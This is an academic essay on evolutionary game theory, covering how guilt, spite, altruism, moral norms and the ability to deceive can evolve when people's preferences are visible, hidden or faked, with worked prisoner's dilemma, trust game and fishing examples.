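Binmore objected that Gauthier had changed the game. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, neither player's choice can influence the other's. If the players first choose their characters, and each can see the other's character before acting, they are playing a game with an extra stage. Cooperation may be rational in that game, but this doesn't make it rational in the prisoner's dilemma.

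The objection also draws on what economists mean by utility. Isaac (1995), in *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior*, quotes Binmore's view that a utility function merely expresses that a person's choices are consistent. If the payoffs already reflect everything that bears on a player's choice, then a player who cooperates when she could have cheated did not have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

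Gauthier can accept the point about the extra stage. His argument is that an egoist's way of choosing affects the situations he finds himself in, and people usually know something about each other before they deal. The point about utility is more difficult for him, because he thinks a person can value cheating more highly than cooperating and still not cheat. Separating material payoffs from subjective utility makes this point easier to answer, because a game can then be a prisoner's dilemma in money but not in utility.

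### What a changed preference does

MacIntosh accepts that the game has two stages, and in his version a person first chooses new preferences because they serve the ones she already has, then acts on the new ones. Suppose she comes to feel enough guilt that cheating a cooperator is worth 2 to her instead of 5, while mutual cooperation is still worth 3. Cooperating with him now best satisfies her preferences, so explaining why she does it requires no theory of constraint.

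An agent who has changed her preferences, rather than only made a resolution, no longer has her old preferences to give her a reason to cheat once her partner has acted. She could get 5 by returning to those preferences and cheating, but she now regards 5 gained that way as worth only 2. MacIntosh builds this stability into his definition of rational preferences, which counts a set of preferences as rational if no other set would do more to satisfy the preferences in it. In material terms she still gives up 2 units each time she keeps faith, and Parfit could say that this is bad for her, but she is no longer acting against her own aims.

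The toxin puzzle does not arise for someone who would mind going back on her intention more than being ill for a day, but few people are like that. Levy observes that people break promises to themselves more easily than promises to others, and that the guilt feels different. Defaulting on a loan wrongs the lender, so guilt might make a borrower repay even if it would never make him drink the toxin.

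Appeals to preferences can explain too much, since one can invent a preference to fit whatever a person does. Isaac's example, like Frank's, is tipping a waiter one will never see again. A "taste for tipping" would explain only the tip, whereas a sense of fair exchange would also explain how people behave in other dealings.

Guilt doesn't guarantee cooperation when both players choose at the same time. With a guilt of 3 units, a player does better by cooperating only if she thinks her partner is more likely than not to cooperate. Two people with a conscience who doubt each other will both defect, and neither will feel guilty. If one of them moves first, this problem disappears because the other can see what he did.

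For simultaneous choices, MacIntosh proposes a preference that depends on the partner's preferences, much as a computer program might condition its move on another program's code. The player wants to cooperate with people who share her preferences, unless she expects them to defect. She also wants to defect against people who cooperate with everyone, since they would cooperate with her anyway. That makes sense for someone choosing preferences for profit, but it is odd for a conscience to let her cheat the most trusting people she meets. The conditional cooperator in Gauthier's lectures is kinder, because she cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate.

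MacIntosh's solution also requires people to be able to change what they want. Parfit mentions drugs and hypnosis as ways to acquire a disposition that one thinks would be irrational to act on, and Frank's diner hopes to preserve his honesty by leaving tips. People rarely come to care about honesty just by noticing that they would profit from caring. Someone who inherits these feelings or grows up with them never has to make the choice Gauthier describes.

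## Evolution when others can see your preferences

A conscience that people inherit or grow up with spreads if those who have it end up with more descendants or imitators than those who don't. Frank worked out when this happens for two fixed types, honest people and cheats. Economists have since developed a more general method, which allows for many kinds of preferences and assumes that people act rationally on the ones they have. Its results are clearest when people can see each other's preferences before they act. Guilt then spreads in dealings that depend on trust, but spite spreads in some others for much the same reason.

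### The indirect evolutionary approach

Evolutionary game theory usually assumes that individuals are programmed to play a certain strategy and that higher-earning strategies become more common. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, points out that this conflicts with the idea that people understand their situation and choose what to do. Most economists instead assume that people choose rationally, but take their preferences as given.

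Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari combined the two in 1992 by letting the preferences themselves evolve. Alger and Weibull's *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (2018) calls Güth and Yaari's paper particularly influential for later formal work. The name "indirect evolutionary approach" comes from Güth and Kliemt's *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach* (1998).

The method starts with a population in which people have different preferences, inherited from their parents or acquired by imitation. They meet in pairs, and each maximises her own subjective utility given what she expects the other to do. Modellers usually assume that the pair reaches a Nash equilibrium, calculated from these subjective utilities. The modeller then counts only each player's material gains. Preferences whose holders gained more become more common, and the process repeats with the new population. Guilt can therefore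 change what people do, but feeling guilty does not in itself make anyone less successful.

Behaviour adjusts much faster than the mix of preferences does. A modeller can therefore hold the mix fixed while working out how people will act, then work out how their earnings will change the mix.

A conscience can benefit people materially even when they aren't seeking material gain, much as a company can profit without aiming to. *The Evolution of Trust(worthiness) in the Net* (Güth and Kliemt, 2004) mentions German and Japanese companies run by engineers who put quality first. This often looked foolish in the short run, but it proved profitable in the long run, and the companies survived without having aimed at profit.

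Modellers test whether a preference is evolutionarily stable by imagining a population in which everyone has it and adding a few mutants with a different one. The preference passes if the residents earn more than the mutants whenever the mutants are rare. Selfish preferences, meaning concern only for one's own material payoff, always pass when nobody else's choice affects the result. Someone deciding alone which of two fields to plant may get a worse harvest, and never a better one, by caring about anything other than the harvest. Another preference can therefore do better than selfishness only by changing how other people act.

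### A trust game with visible guilt

Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000), in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*, study a game in which this can happen. A trustor decides whether to trust a trustee. If she doesn't, each gets 0.4 (the numbers are illustrative). If she does, he can reward her, which gives each of them 0.8, or exploit her, which gives him 1 and her nothing.

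Suppose the guilt from exploiting her would lower the trustee's utility by g. Rewarding her gives him 0.8 and exploiting her gives him 1 − g, so he rewards her if g is more than 0.2. All trustees with g above 0.2 behave the same way and earn the same, so selection in this game favours a conscience strong enough to prevent exploitation but doesn't favour a stronger one.

If the trustor can see how much guilt the trustee would feel, she trusts him when it is more than 0.2 and otherwise keeps her 0.4. Trustees who would feel that much guilt therefore earn 0.8. Guiltless trustees would take 1 if trusted, but they earn only 0.4 because no one trusts them.

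People in the model are trustors half the time and trustees the other half. A trustor's conscience doesn't affect her earnings, because she has nothing to feel guilty about in that role. If a tenth of the population is guilt-prone, every trustor earns 0.44 on average. Guilt-prone people then average 0.62 over both roles, and everyone else averages 0.42. If nine-tenths are guilt-prone, the averages are 0.78 and 0.58. Guilt-prone people earn 0.2 more on average whatever their share of the population, so guilt spreads until everyone has enough of it to be trustworthy.

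The first guilt-prone trustee in a population of egoists needs only an egoist who can see that trusting him will bring her 0.8 instead of 0.4. Gauthier's model has a threshold that is absent here, because a constrained maximiser can cooperate only with another constrained maximiser and so gains nothing when she is alone, even if everyone can read her perfectly. Conscience can therefore become established more easily when one party moves first and only the other's honesty is in doubt.

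Guilt can spread even if some trustors can't tell guilty trustees from guiltless ones. Those trustors will trust everyone if more than half the population is guilty, because their expected return is then above 0.4, and will otherwise trust nobody. While guilty people are in the minority, they earn more than guiltless people as long as some trustors can recognise them. Once guilty people are in the majority, guiltless trustees can exploit the trustors who can't tell the difference. According to a formula derived by Güth and colleagues, guilt then keeps spreading only if more than a third of trustors can tell the types apart. If none can, guiltless trustees earn more whenever people are trusting.

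### Why inefficient outcomes can be invaded

The trust game compares only two kinds of people. In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya asked what happens if mutants can have any preferences over the outcomes of a game. Their proof, as reported in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability* (Herold and Kuzmics, 2009), shows that when people can see each other's preferences, a population can be stable only if its outcome is efficient. An outcome is efficient if no strategy would give two players a higher material payoff if both used it.

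Frank's prisoner's dilemma, with T = 6, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, shows how a preference for conditional cooperation can spread when others can see it. If everyone is selfish, everyone defects and earns 2. Suppose a few mutants appear who like to match the other player, cooperating if he cooperates and defecting if he defects. A mutant can see that a selfish resident will defect, so she defects too and both earn 2. When two mutants meet, they can cooperate and earn 4. If mutants make up 1 per cent of the population, they average 2.02 and the residents 2, so the mutants spread.

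Two mutants could also both defect, since each would be matching the other, and they would then gain nothing. But on the usual definition, residents are unstable if mutants can do better in even one equilibrium.

Biologists call a similar argument the secret handshake, a metaphor Arthur Robson introduced in 1990. In his version, mutants recognise each other by a signal that residents don't notice. When preferences are visible, residents do notice that the mutants are different, but they behave as before because they care only about outcomes, and the mutants treat them exactly as other residents do.

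Efficiency is necessary but not sufficient for stability. If everyone cooperated unconditionally, each would earn the efficient payoff of 4, but a selfish mutant would earn 6 in each interaction with them. To last, cooperators must withhold cooperation from people who would exploit it. Gauthier's constrained maximisers do this, as do the trustors who refuse to deal with trustees who feel no guilt.

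### Caring about what the other person is like

The proof assumes that people care about outcomes but not about the preferences of the person they are dealing with. Herold and Kuzmics change only this assumption, by letting a player's preferences over outcomes depend on the other player's preferences. This removes the pressure towards efficiency.

A population playing the prisoner's dilemma could consist of people who cooperate with each other only a quarter of the time. When matched with their own kind, each prefers to cooperate if the other's probability of cooperating is below a quarter, prefers to defect if it is above a quarter, and is indifferent at exactly a quarter. With the payoffs above, they earn 2.5 each, far less than the 4 they could earn. They are purely spiteful towards anyone unlike themselves and always defect against them.

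A small group of mutants who cooperate with one another now cannot spread. They earn at most 2 against a resident, so if they are 1 per cent of the population, they average at most 2.02, while the residents average almost 2.5. The residents' arrangement is wasteful, but their hostility to outsiders protects it. Mutants who made up more than a fifth of the population could still displace the residents, because they would meet each other often enough to earn more, but the definition of stability covers only small invasions.

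Herold and Kuzmics prove that the same construction works for any outcome in which both players use the same strategy and earn more than they could guarantee themselves against a hostile opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, that guaranteed payoff is 2, so populations that cooperate rarely, often or always can all be stable. Adding more kinds of preference to the model wouldn't change this, because no mutant, whatever its preferences, can do well against residents determined to hold its payoff down.

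Their second argument is that people who don't discriminate are vulnerable even when their outcome is efficient. Suppose everyone cooperates and earns 4. A variant then appears that treats everyone in the population as the residents do, but would cooperate with a certain type that doesn't exist yet, even if that type defected. This difference doesn't affect anyone's behaviour while that type is absent, so the variant can gradually replace the residents by chance. If the type then appears, it can defect against people of the variant and earn 6 from each of them.

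This sequence of events is rather contrived, and the proof shows only that it is possible. But people do care about the motives of those they deal with. In an experiment by Gary Charness and David Levine, a worker's wage was the sum of an amount the firm chose and a random amount. Workers responded differently to the same wage depending on whether the firm had been generous and unlucky or mean and lucky. Herold and Kuzmics admit that participants may instead be punishing uncooperative behaviour out of a habit that makes sense only in repeated dealings.

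Discriminating preferences also seem harder to read, because an observer would have to know how a person feels about every other type. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, residents only have to recognise that someone isn't one of them, and then defect.

The theory therefore predicts little about how well people will treat each other. If preferences are visible and can depend on the other person's, evolution could produce a society of honest traders or a clannish one that cooperates only now and then. Predicting which would require an independent reason to think that certain preferences are more likely to arise than others.

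### When goodwill spreads and when spite does

The trust game makes commitment look benign because the trustee's guilt benefits the trustor too. Alger works through a case in which a visible preference helps its owner by hurting the other party. Two people fish in the same lake, and the more one of them fishes, the less the other gains from each extra hour. If one puts in effort x and the other y, the first earns

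(10 − y/2)x − x².

Two selfish fishers each put in an effort of 4 and earn 16. Suppose a spiteful fisher replaces one of them, and she tries to maximize her own earnings minus half of the other's. She raises her effort to 4.52, because fishing more reduces the other's catch. The selfish fisher sees that she is spiteful and expects her to fish hard, so he cuts his own effort to 3.87. She earns 16.02 and he earns 14.98. A few spiteful people among selfish ones therefore earn slightly more than the selfish ones earn from each other, so spite can spread.

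She gains only because he fishes less. If he had kept his effort at 4, she would have earned less than 16 with any effort other than 4. Her spite commits her to overfishing, much as guilt commits the trustee to repaying.

Spite this strong can't take over the population, because two spiteful fishers earn only 14.81 each, less than a selfish fisher earns against a spiteful one. The population settles at about 13 per cent spiteful. Milder spite can take over. Among preferences that put a fixed weight on the other person's earnings, the weight that no other can invade is k/(2 − k), where k measures how one person's effort affects the return on the other's effort. In the lake k is −1/2, so the stable weight is −1/5.

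Economists call efforts strategic substitutes when more effort by one person lowers the return on the other's, as in the lake example, and strategic complements when it raises that return, as in much teamwork. Changing the minus sign before y/2 to a plus makes k equal to 1/2 and turns the lake example into a joint project. The stable weight is then 1/3, so people care about their partner's earnings a third as much as their own.

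| | Lake: spite with weight 1/5 | Joint project: altruism with weight 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two selfish people earns | 16.00 | 44.44 |
| The unselfish or spiteful person earns, against a selfish one | 16.07 | 44.63 |
| The selfish person earns, against that person | 15.58 | 46.49 |
| Each of two spiteful or two altruistic people earns | 15.63 | 46.88 |

In the joint project, an altruist works harder than a selfish person would because her work benefits her partner. Her partner can see this and works harder too, because her effort makes his more productive. A lone altruist among selfish people gains from this, though her selfish partner gains more. Once altruists are common, a selfish newcomer earns 46.49 with them, less than the 46.88 they earn with each other, so selfishness can't spread again.

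Herold and Kuzmics list a 1998 paper by Helmut Bester and Werner Güth among the works that found an evolutionary rationale for unselfish preferences of this general kind. The two games suggest that whether altruism spreads depends on whether effort helps or hurts the other person. In both games, a player benefits from being known as someone who will put in more effort than is selfishly best. That extra effort comes from altruism when effort helps the other person and from spite when it hurts him. Altruism therefore spreads in the joint project because the partner responds by working harder, but it would fail in the lake game, where an altruist would fish less and her selfish neighbour would respond by fishing more.

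Spite leaves everyone who fishes the lake worse off. Fishers in a population that has evolved mild spite earn 15.63 each, compared with 16 for selfish fishers and 16.67 if both held back. This result differs from that of Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya because which commitments evolve depends a good deal on which ones are available. Their model allows every possible preference over outcomes, including those of mutants who would cooperate with each other and overfish against everyone else, while the lake example includes only people who put some fixed weight on the other's earnings.

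Selfishness is generally unstable when preferences are visible. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, established this for almost every game and almost every family of departures from selfishness. Alger describes a version of the result for games where players choose from a continuous range of actions and payoffs vary smoothly with those actions. In such games, some other preference can always invade a selfish population, though it need not be conscience-like.

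In the ultimatum game, visible anger can spread through a whole population without changing average earnings. When a proposer divides 4 euros, a calm responder gets 1 euro, while a responder visibly ready to refuse anything below 3 gets 3. If people play both roles equally often, calm people in a calm population average 2 euros, and the first angry person averages 3. Anger therefore spreads until everyone has it. Proposers then keep 1 euro and responders get 3, so the average is still 2 euros.

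### Why moral norms might feel external

Moral talk is one way people might learn about each other's preferences. In *A commitment account of norm externalisation*, Khan uses this idea to explain why people tend to experience moral norms as demands that come from outside and apply to everyone, whereas they treat tastes as their own. In a study that Khan cites, children aged four to six often granted that grapes were yummy only "for some people", but they didn't say this about good and bad actions.

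The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2018 that this experience, which he calls externalisation, helps cooperators find each other. Someone who merely liked being honest might not object to dishonest partners, who would then exploit her. If she instead regards honesty as binding on everyone, she will demand it of her partners as well as herself. Khan adds an account of how this works between two people.

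Khan argues that moral criticism can work as a commitment. If Sandy tells Betty that it was terrible of Danny to leave his baby home alone, Betty will expect Sandy not to do the same. If Sandy then leaves her own baby home alone, Betty will think she is a hypocrite and may avoid her in future.

Khan shows the effect in a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each get a payoff of 3 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. If they split up, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 2. Both do best if they hunt stag together, but hunting stag is risky for anyone who doubts the other. If one hunter has committed herself to hunting stag, and breaking that commitment would lower her payoff by 2, then hunting hare gives her 0 if the other hunts stag and −1 if he hunts hare. Hunting stag still gives her 3 or 0, so she will hunt stag whatever he does. If he knows this, he will hunt stag too.

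Experiments by Jillian Jordan and colleagues give this some support. People judged hypocrites more harshly than those who did the same thing without having condemned it. They were more lenient towards people who condemned a behaviour but admitted to sometimes doing it themselves, which suggests that they object to the false signal. Condemning someone else's behaviour also improved people's opinion of the speaker more than a direct claim to behave well did.

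Another advantage of a norm that applies to everyone is that the listener needs to know very little about the speaker. If Sandy criticises Danny for missing his tribe's ritual dance, Betty learns nothing about Sandy's own plans unless she knows that Sandy belongs to the tribe. But if Sandy criticises him for stealing, Betty can infer that Sandy holds herself to the same rule. Khan thinks this advantage grew as human groups became larger and people dealt more often with strangers.

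The proposal does not strictly apply to one-shot interactions, because the penalty for hypocrisy is losing future partners. Khan relies on reputation because people can easily lie about their moral views, and gives guilt a supporting role in groups too large for news of a betrayal to reach the next partner. The proposal also seems to me to explain how people talk about norms better than how they experience them. Khan accepts that Sandy need not feel the norm as external, as long as Betty believes she does. Without that feeling, Sandy could still make the same commitment in the same words, and would have the same reason to keep it as long as Betty might find out if she broke it.

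## Evolution when preferences are hidden or can be faked

In the trust game, guilt spreads because trustors can see who would feel it. If no trustor can see this, they know only how common guilt is, so they trust everyone when more than half the population is guilt-prone and no one otherwise.

While trustors trust everyone, guilt-prone trustees earn 0.8 and guiltless ones earn 1, so the guiltless spread until only half the population is guilt-prone. Below that share, trustors stop trusting and both kinds of trustee earn 0.4. Guilt then makes no difference to a trustee's payoff, since he never gets the chance to exploit anyone.

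Brennan, Güth and Kliemt (1997), in *Trust in the Shadow of the Courts*, argue that guilt slowly disappears even then, because trustors sometimes make mistakes. If one trustor in a hundred trusts when she shouldn't, guilt-prone trustees get an average payoff of 0.404 and guiltless ones 0.406. The difference is a hundredth of what it was when everyone trusted, but guilt brings no advantage to offset it.

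### Paying to find out

Brennan and colleagues also let trustors pay for information about a trustee, for instance from an inquiry agency. If a perfectly reliable report costs 0.1, it is worth buying only when between 25 and 75 per cent of the population is guilt-prone. When few trustees are guilt-prone, the trustor usually learns only that she should keep her money. When nearly all are, she does almost as well by trusting blindly.

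Within that range trustors trust only the guilt-prone, who earn 0.8 while the guiltless earn 0.4, so guilt spreads. Above 75 per cent trustors trust everyone without buying reports, and the guiltless gain ground until the guilt-prone share is back at 75 per cent. Below 25 per cent trustors neither buy reports nor trust, and their mistakes gradually eliminate guilt. If the report were right only nine times in ten, it would be worth 0.1 only between 35 and 65 per cent. Even a perfect report is never worth more than 0.2. The result is much like Frank's mixture of honest people and cheats, and it has the same weakness, which is that guilt must already be fairly common before anyone looks for it.

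Güth and colleagues changed one assumption by having people inherit the ability to detect guilt and bear its cost whether or not they can use it. Suppose the ability costs 0.05 in every dealing, which amounts to 0.1 per use because detectors are trustors only half the time. Detectors do better than other people when between 25 and 75 per cent of the population is guilt-prone, as before, but the population no longer settles down. While detectors are common, guilt-proneness spreads. Once more than 75 per cent of people are guilt-prone, detection isn't worth its cost and detectors become rarer. When detectors fall below a third of the population, guiltless people start to gain, and eventually there are enough of them to make detection worthwhile again. The population keeps circling the point where three-quarters of people are guilt-prone and one-third are detectors, without ever reaching it.

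A court can punish people for what they do without knowing their character. In Brennan and colleagues' model, judges come from the same population as traders and are no more honest, yet their courts can make traders who feel no guilt behave honestly. Occasional mistakes still favour people who feel no guilt, and unless judges receive a fixed income, courts only slow the spread of such people. In a society with little trust, badly run courts may even help drive out the people who would have been honest without them.

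### What hidden preferences do in general

The trust game is one case of a general result. In *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* (2001), Ely and Yilankaya found that when nobody can see anyone else's preferences, a stable population must play a Nash equilibrium of the material game. Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo published a similar finding the same year, and Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya later confirmed it in a more general model.

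If residents can't tell that a mutant is different, they treat him as they treat each other. In a large population with random matching, a rare mutant almost always meets residents. His earnings therefore depend only on his own action, and he earns most by doing whatever a selfish person would do. If residents do anything else, some mutant can earn more than they do.

In Alger and Weibull's version of the result, selfish people always do better than people who would behave differently from them, as long as those others are rare. Hidden guilt is therefore safe from selection only where it never changes what a person does. A guilt-prone trustee in a population where nobody trusts, for example, earns exactly what a selfish person earns.

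The result depends on concealment, random matching and a large population. Heller and Mohlin (2019) note in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* that spite can evolve in a small population, because a person who harms one of a few rivals noticeably improves his own relative position.

Most people's preferences are partly visible to others, and Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also studied such intermediate cases. Stable populations still have to be efficient when preferences are almost always visible, and people still have to behave selfishly when preferences are almost always hidden. But even a small chance of recognition can make a population of defectors unstable. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 has a one in a hundred chance of seeing the other's preferences. Mutants who cooperate only when they recognise a fellow mutant average 1.03 against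 each other, while residents earn 1. The mutants defect against residents, so they earn 1 in those encounters too.

Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, shows that a signal that fully reveals preferences can upset an established equilibrium even if it seldom appears. But if the signal carries almost no information, every strict equilibrium (one in which anyone who deviates alone does worse) remains stable, however often the signal appears. This makes sense when mutants are rare. If residents show a sign almost as often as mutants do, a mutant who cooperates with those who show it will mostly be cooperating with residents, who defect. Frank's fallible signs had the same problem when honest people were scarce.

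### Signs that attract mimics

So far, we have assumed a fixed chance of reading someone correctly. But if a sign of honesty wins trust, cheats have a reason to copy it.

In Robson's secret handshake, a sign can catch on and then lose its value. In the same prisoner's dilemma, mutants who cooperate only with people who give a secret sign earn 3 from each other, so they spread among defectors, who earn 1. If they reach nine-tenths of the population, they average 2.8, but a newcomer who gives the sign and defects averages 4.6. As these mimics multiply, honest signers meet them more often and die out. Everyone then earns 1 again, and the process could restart with a new sign. It could not restart if the residents were already using every available sign, a problem that Heller and Mohlin trace to work by Karl Wärneryd and Karl Schlag.

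In a stag hunt, the handshake can last because a hunter who gave the sign and then went after hare would get 2 instead of 3. A handshake can therefore help people coordinate, but it cannot by itself protect them when cheating brings a higher payoff.

Robson and Larry Samuelson argued in 2011, in a passage that Heller and Mohlin quote, that evolution shapes both the signs of people's preferences and the connection between those signs and what people feel. Economists usually justify assuming that preferences are visible by pointing to such signs, for example a tightening of the lips or a flash of the eyes, but both animals and people are known to mislead. Robson and Samuelson concluded that the indirect evolutionary approach "will remain incomplete" until a single model covers preferences, signals and reactions to signals.

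One possible defence is a signal that only people with the right preferences are willing to send. Giving money away is such a signal, because it hurts an altruist less than it hurts a selfish person. According to Heller and Mohlin, Ed Hopkins's 2014 work on costly signals of altruism explains why they may be especially valuable to people who can reason about what others think and want.

In the trust game, though, a public gift can be an honest signal of altruism. Suppose a trustee can give away 0.61 in public before the trustor decides whether to trust him. A selfish trustee won't, because winning her trust raises his earnings by only 0.6, from 0.4 to 1. An altruist who values other people's gains at 30 per cent of his own would give the money away. The gift feels to him like a loss of about 0.43, while the trust it wins is worth 0.52 to him, counting his pleasure at the trustor's gain. He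 would also reward her trust, so she can rely on the signal.

But selection depends only on what he earns, which is 0.8 − 0.61 = 0.19, less than the 0.4 he would have earned by giving nothing. Any gift large enough to deter a mimic leaves the altruist earning less than if he had given nothing, because trust is worth more in money to a cheat than to an honest person. The altruist would earn more if one gift won him a long series of dealings, from which a cheat would be expelled after the first, but that would be a return on reputation, which one-shot interactions rule out. In a single dealing, the sign has to cost a mimic more in material terms than it costs an honest person.

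### When the ability to deceive evolves too

Heller and Mohlin built a model in which preferences and the ability to conceal them evolve together. Each person has a set of preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce fitness more. When two people at different levels meet, there is some chance that the more sophisticated one deceives the other. She then sees his preferences perfectly and can make him believe anything about what she will do. If she fails, or if they are equally sophisticated, each sees the other's preferences and they play a Nash equilibrium based on them.

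Cooperation survives in this model if the sophistication needed to deceive others lowers a player's payoff enough. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player gains 2 by cheating a cooperator. Suppose everyone cooperates at the lowest level of sophistication, and a mutant has a higher level that lowers her payoff by 0.5 but lets her deceive one partner in five. She can cooperate with the other four, so deception adds only 0.4 to her average payoff, less than the 0.5 she loses. If she could deceive two partners in five, it would add 0.8, and her type would spread.

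Heller and Mohlin express this as a single number, the effective cost of deception. For each level, they divide its extra cost by the chance that someone at that level deceives a person at the lowest level. The effective cost is the smallest result. In the first case above, it is 2.5, assuming no other level gives a smaller result. In the second, it is at most 1.25. Cooperation is stable if the effective cost is more than the 2 units a player can gain by cheating.

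They also find that in almost all games, only efficient outcomes can be stable, however easy deception is. Easy deception can still do harm. If it makes cooperation unstable in the prisoner's dilemma, the population has no stable outcome, because the inefficient outcomes are unstable too.

Heller and Mohlin's efficiency result depends on equally sophisticated people being able to see each other's preferences. Even among expert deceivers, mutants with the same skill can then recognise each other and cooperate, as in Robson's handshake. This is a lot to assume about expert liars, although Heller and Mohlin call the assumption seemingly mild and also consider a version in which people see each other's preferences less clearly. They also assume that anyone who is good at deceiving others is equally good at seeing through them, so the model excludes a cheat who can hide his own intentions but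 can't read anyone else's.

### Meeting your own kind more often

If people with the same preferences meet more often than chance would bring about, honesty can survive even when nobody can see it. Alger and Weibull established in 2013 which preferences evolution favours under such assortative matching. They call a person who has them *Homo moralis*. She gives some weight to what she would earn given what her partner is actually doing, and some to what she would earn if her partner did the same as she does. If she does x and her partner does y, her utility is

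(1 − k) × (her payoff from x when her partner does y) + k × (her payoff from x when her partner also does x).

The weight k measures how much she considers what would happen if everyone acted as she does. She is selfish at k = 0, and at k = 1 she does whatever would be best for her if everyone did it, which Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's categorical imperative. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, her utilities are as follows.

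| | Her partner cooperates | Her partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 | 3k |
| She defects | 5 − 4k | 1 |

She prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if 3 > 5 − 4k, or k > 1/2, and with a defector if 3k > 1, or k > 1/3. These thresholds assume that she must either cooperate or defect. If she can also randomise, she will cooperate every time with a reliable cooperator only if k is at least 2/3.

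*Homo moralis* has an odd sort of conscience, since with k at 0.4 she would cooperate with a defector and cheat a cooperator. A conditional cooperator does the opposite, because he responds to how his partner behaves. *Homo moralis* considers what would happen if her partner copied her. In this game, a defector loses more from being copied when his partner cooperates than when his partner defects, but he also has more to gain by defecting.

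Alger and Weibull measure assortment by how much more often residents meet residents than rare mutants do. If residents almost always meet residents and mutants do so only 30 per cent of the time, the index of assortativity is 0.7. Alger and Weibull prove that when preferences are hidden, the stable value of k equals this index. Assortment protects cooperation by making rare defectors meet each other more often. If the index is 0.7, rare defectors in a population of cooperators who each earn 3 would meet each other 70 per cent of the time. They would average 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2 and die out.

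The trust game needs less assortment. Suppose everyone trusts others and rewards trust, earning 0.8. Someone who trusts others but exploits those who trust him averages 0.9 over the two roles. If everyone did the same, each would average 0.5. *Homo moralis* therefore rewards trust if 0.9(1 − k) + 0.5k is less than 0.8, that is, if k is more than 1/4. By the same calculation, rare exploiters die out if the index of assortativity is more than 1/4, even though no trustor can recognise them.

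Here an honest person gains from assortment, because her partners tend to be honest too. Nobody needs to know about her conscience or respond to it, so this mechanism differs from commitment and is close to kinship. Alger and Weibull illustrate it with a new trait that appears in one person, then passes to siblings in the next generation and to cousins in the one after. If the trait is genetically dominant, the index of assortativity for siblings is 1/2. Geography, language and culture also bring similar people together, but between strangers who meet purely by chance the index is zero, and the stable *Homo moralis* is selfish.

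### Choosing partners

People can also create assortment by seeking out partners like themselves, as Frank's honest players did with the help of signs. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, model this search more generally. In their model, people form pairs and agree on how to play, and they may let a coin toss decide between options. The agreement must be one that neither partner wants to break. The pairing is stable if no two people would both rather leave their partners and make an agreement with each other.

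Suppose first that preferences are visible. Selfish people protect their own payoffs but may be stuck with mutual defection. People who want to maximise the pair's total payoff can cooperate but are easy to exploit. If T in the prisoner's dilemma were 7 instead of 5, the total would be largest when one player cheated the other (7 and 0, compared with 3 and 3 for mutual cooperation), so someone who cared only about the total would accept the 0 every time.

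Wang and Wu find two kinds of preference that avoid both weaknesses. Morally constrained selfish people put the total first and their own share second. Two of them would toss a coin for the 7, averaging 3.5 each, and each would leave a partner who offered less. Parochial efficient people maximise the total with their own kind and get no satisfaction from dealing with anyone else.

When preferences are hidden, people in the model choose partners by public labels and know how common each type is under each label. Morally constrained selfish people may now stay in bad pairings, because if one of them proposes the coin toss to a stranger, a different type could accept and then play to suit himself, leaving her worse off than before. Parochial people don't face this risk. They get nothing they value from other types anyway, so they can only gain by looking for their own kind. Wang and Wu prove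 that in every stable outcome people pair up only with others who have the same label, and that everyone with a label that might include parochial people plays efficiently. Parochial people then earn on average at least as much as any rival type, however common the rival is.

This result depends mostly on how easily people can change partners. Wang and Wu treat stability as the end of a frictionless process in which people freely make and compare offers. In their informal account of how labels might come to reveal character, people see who leaves whom and how they then behave. That is already a kind of reputation, so the result applies less directly to two strangers who meet once and have nobody else to turn to. The result also requires people to care more about their partner's type than about their own material payoff. A parochial person who deals with a cheat still loses money, even though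 she may feel no worse off.

### One preference instead of many rules

Another kind of competitor ignores other people's preferences altogether, such as a fisher who always puts in the same effort, however spiteful his neighbour is. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton add such people to the standard model and find that altruism and spite are no longer evolutionarily stable, because a newcomer can do as well as the residents by always putting in the effort they put in with each other. If working out a best response reduces fitness even slightly, the only stable strategy is to put in the selfish equilibrium effort as a fixed habit.

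When people play many different games, someone who relies on habits needs a separate one for each game and has to learn when to use it, while someone who maximises a utility function can apply the same preference everywhere. A single general preference may therefore be less demanding than a long list of special rules.

DiGiovanni and colleagues tested the idea in simulations with ten players and two games of the lake or joint-project kind. In each of 30 rounds, players usually switched to the best response to someone chosen at random from the population, and occasionally to a random strategy. When there was no penalty for extra rules, most populations ended up playing the selfish equilibrium. When the penalty for each rule was large enough, altruistic or spiteful preferences took over, depending on the mix of games. Mild altruism emerged when games in which effort helped the other player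 were as common as games in which it hurt them. But when one of the games came up only once in 20,000 interactions, a single habit did better than any preference.

In the runs that varied the mix of games, each rule reduced a player's payoff by 0.002, about 1 per cent of what a selfish player earned in the game where effort was harmful. The ability to reason reduced it by only 0.00001, or 200 times less. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio might look unrealistically large, but defend it on the grounds that a mind has to develop the ability to reason only once, while it has to develop each new habit separately.

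A fitness penalty for complexity also hinders the secret handshake. Mutants who behave one way with residents and another way with their own kind need a more complicated strategy than the residents do. While these mutants are rare, they almost never meet each other, so they lose fitness to the extra complexity and gain almost nothing from it. This could explain why inefficient populations persist even when people can observe one another's preferences.

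DiGiovanni and colleagues still assume that people know each other's preferences, so their model doesn't show how a hidden conscience could survive. But the same reasoning might extend to a person whose character is visible in most dealings and hidden in a few. Suppose a trustee is honest when trustors can read him, and considers cheating in the 10% of dealings where they can't read him but trust him anyway. He gains 0.2 each time he cheats, or 0.02 per dealing on average. If having to tell the two kinds of dealing apart lowers his payoff by more than that average gain, he does better to be honest in all of them.

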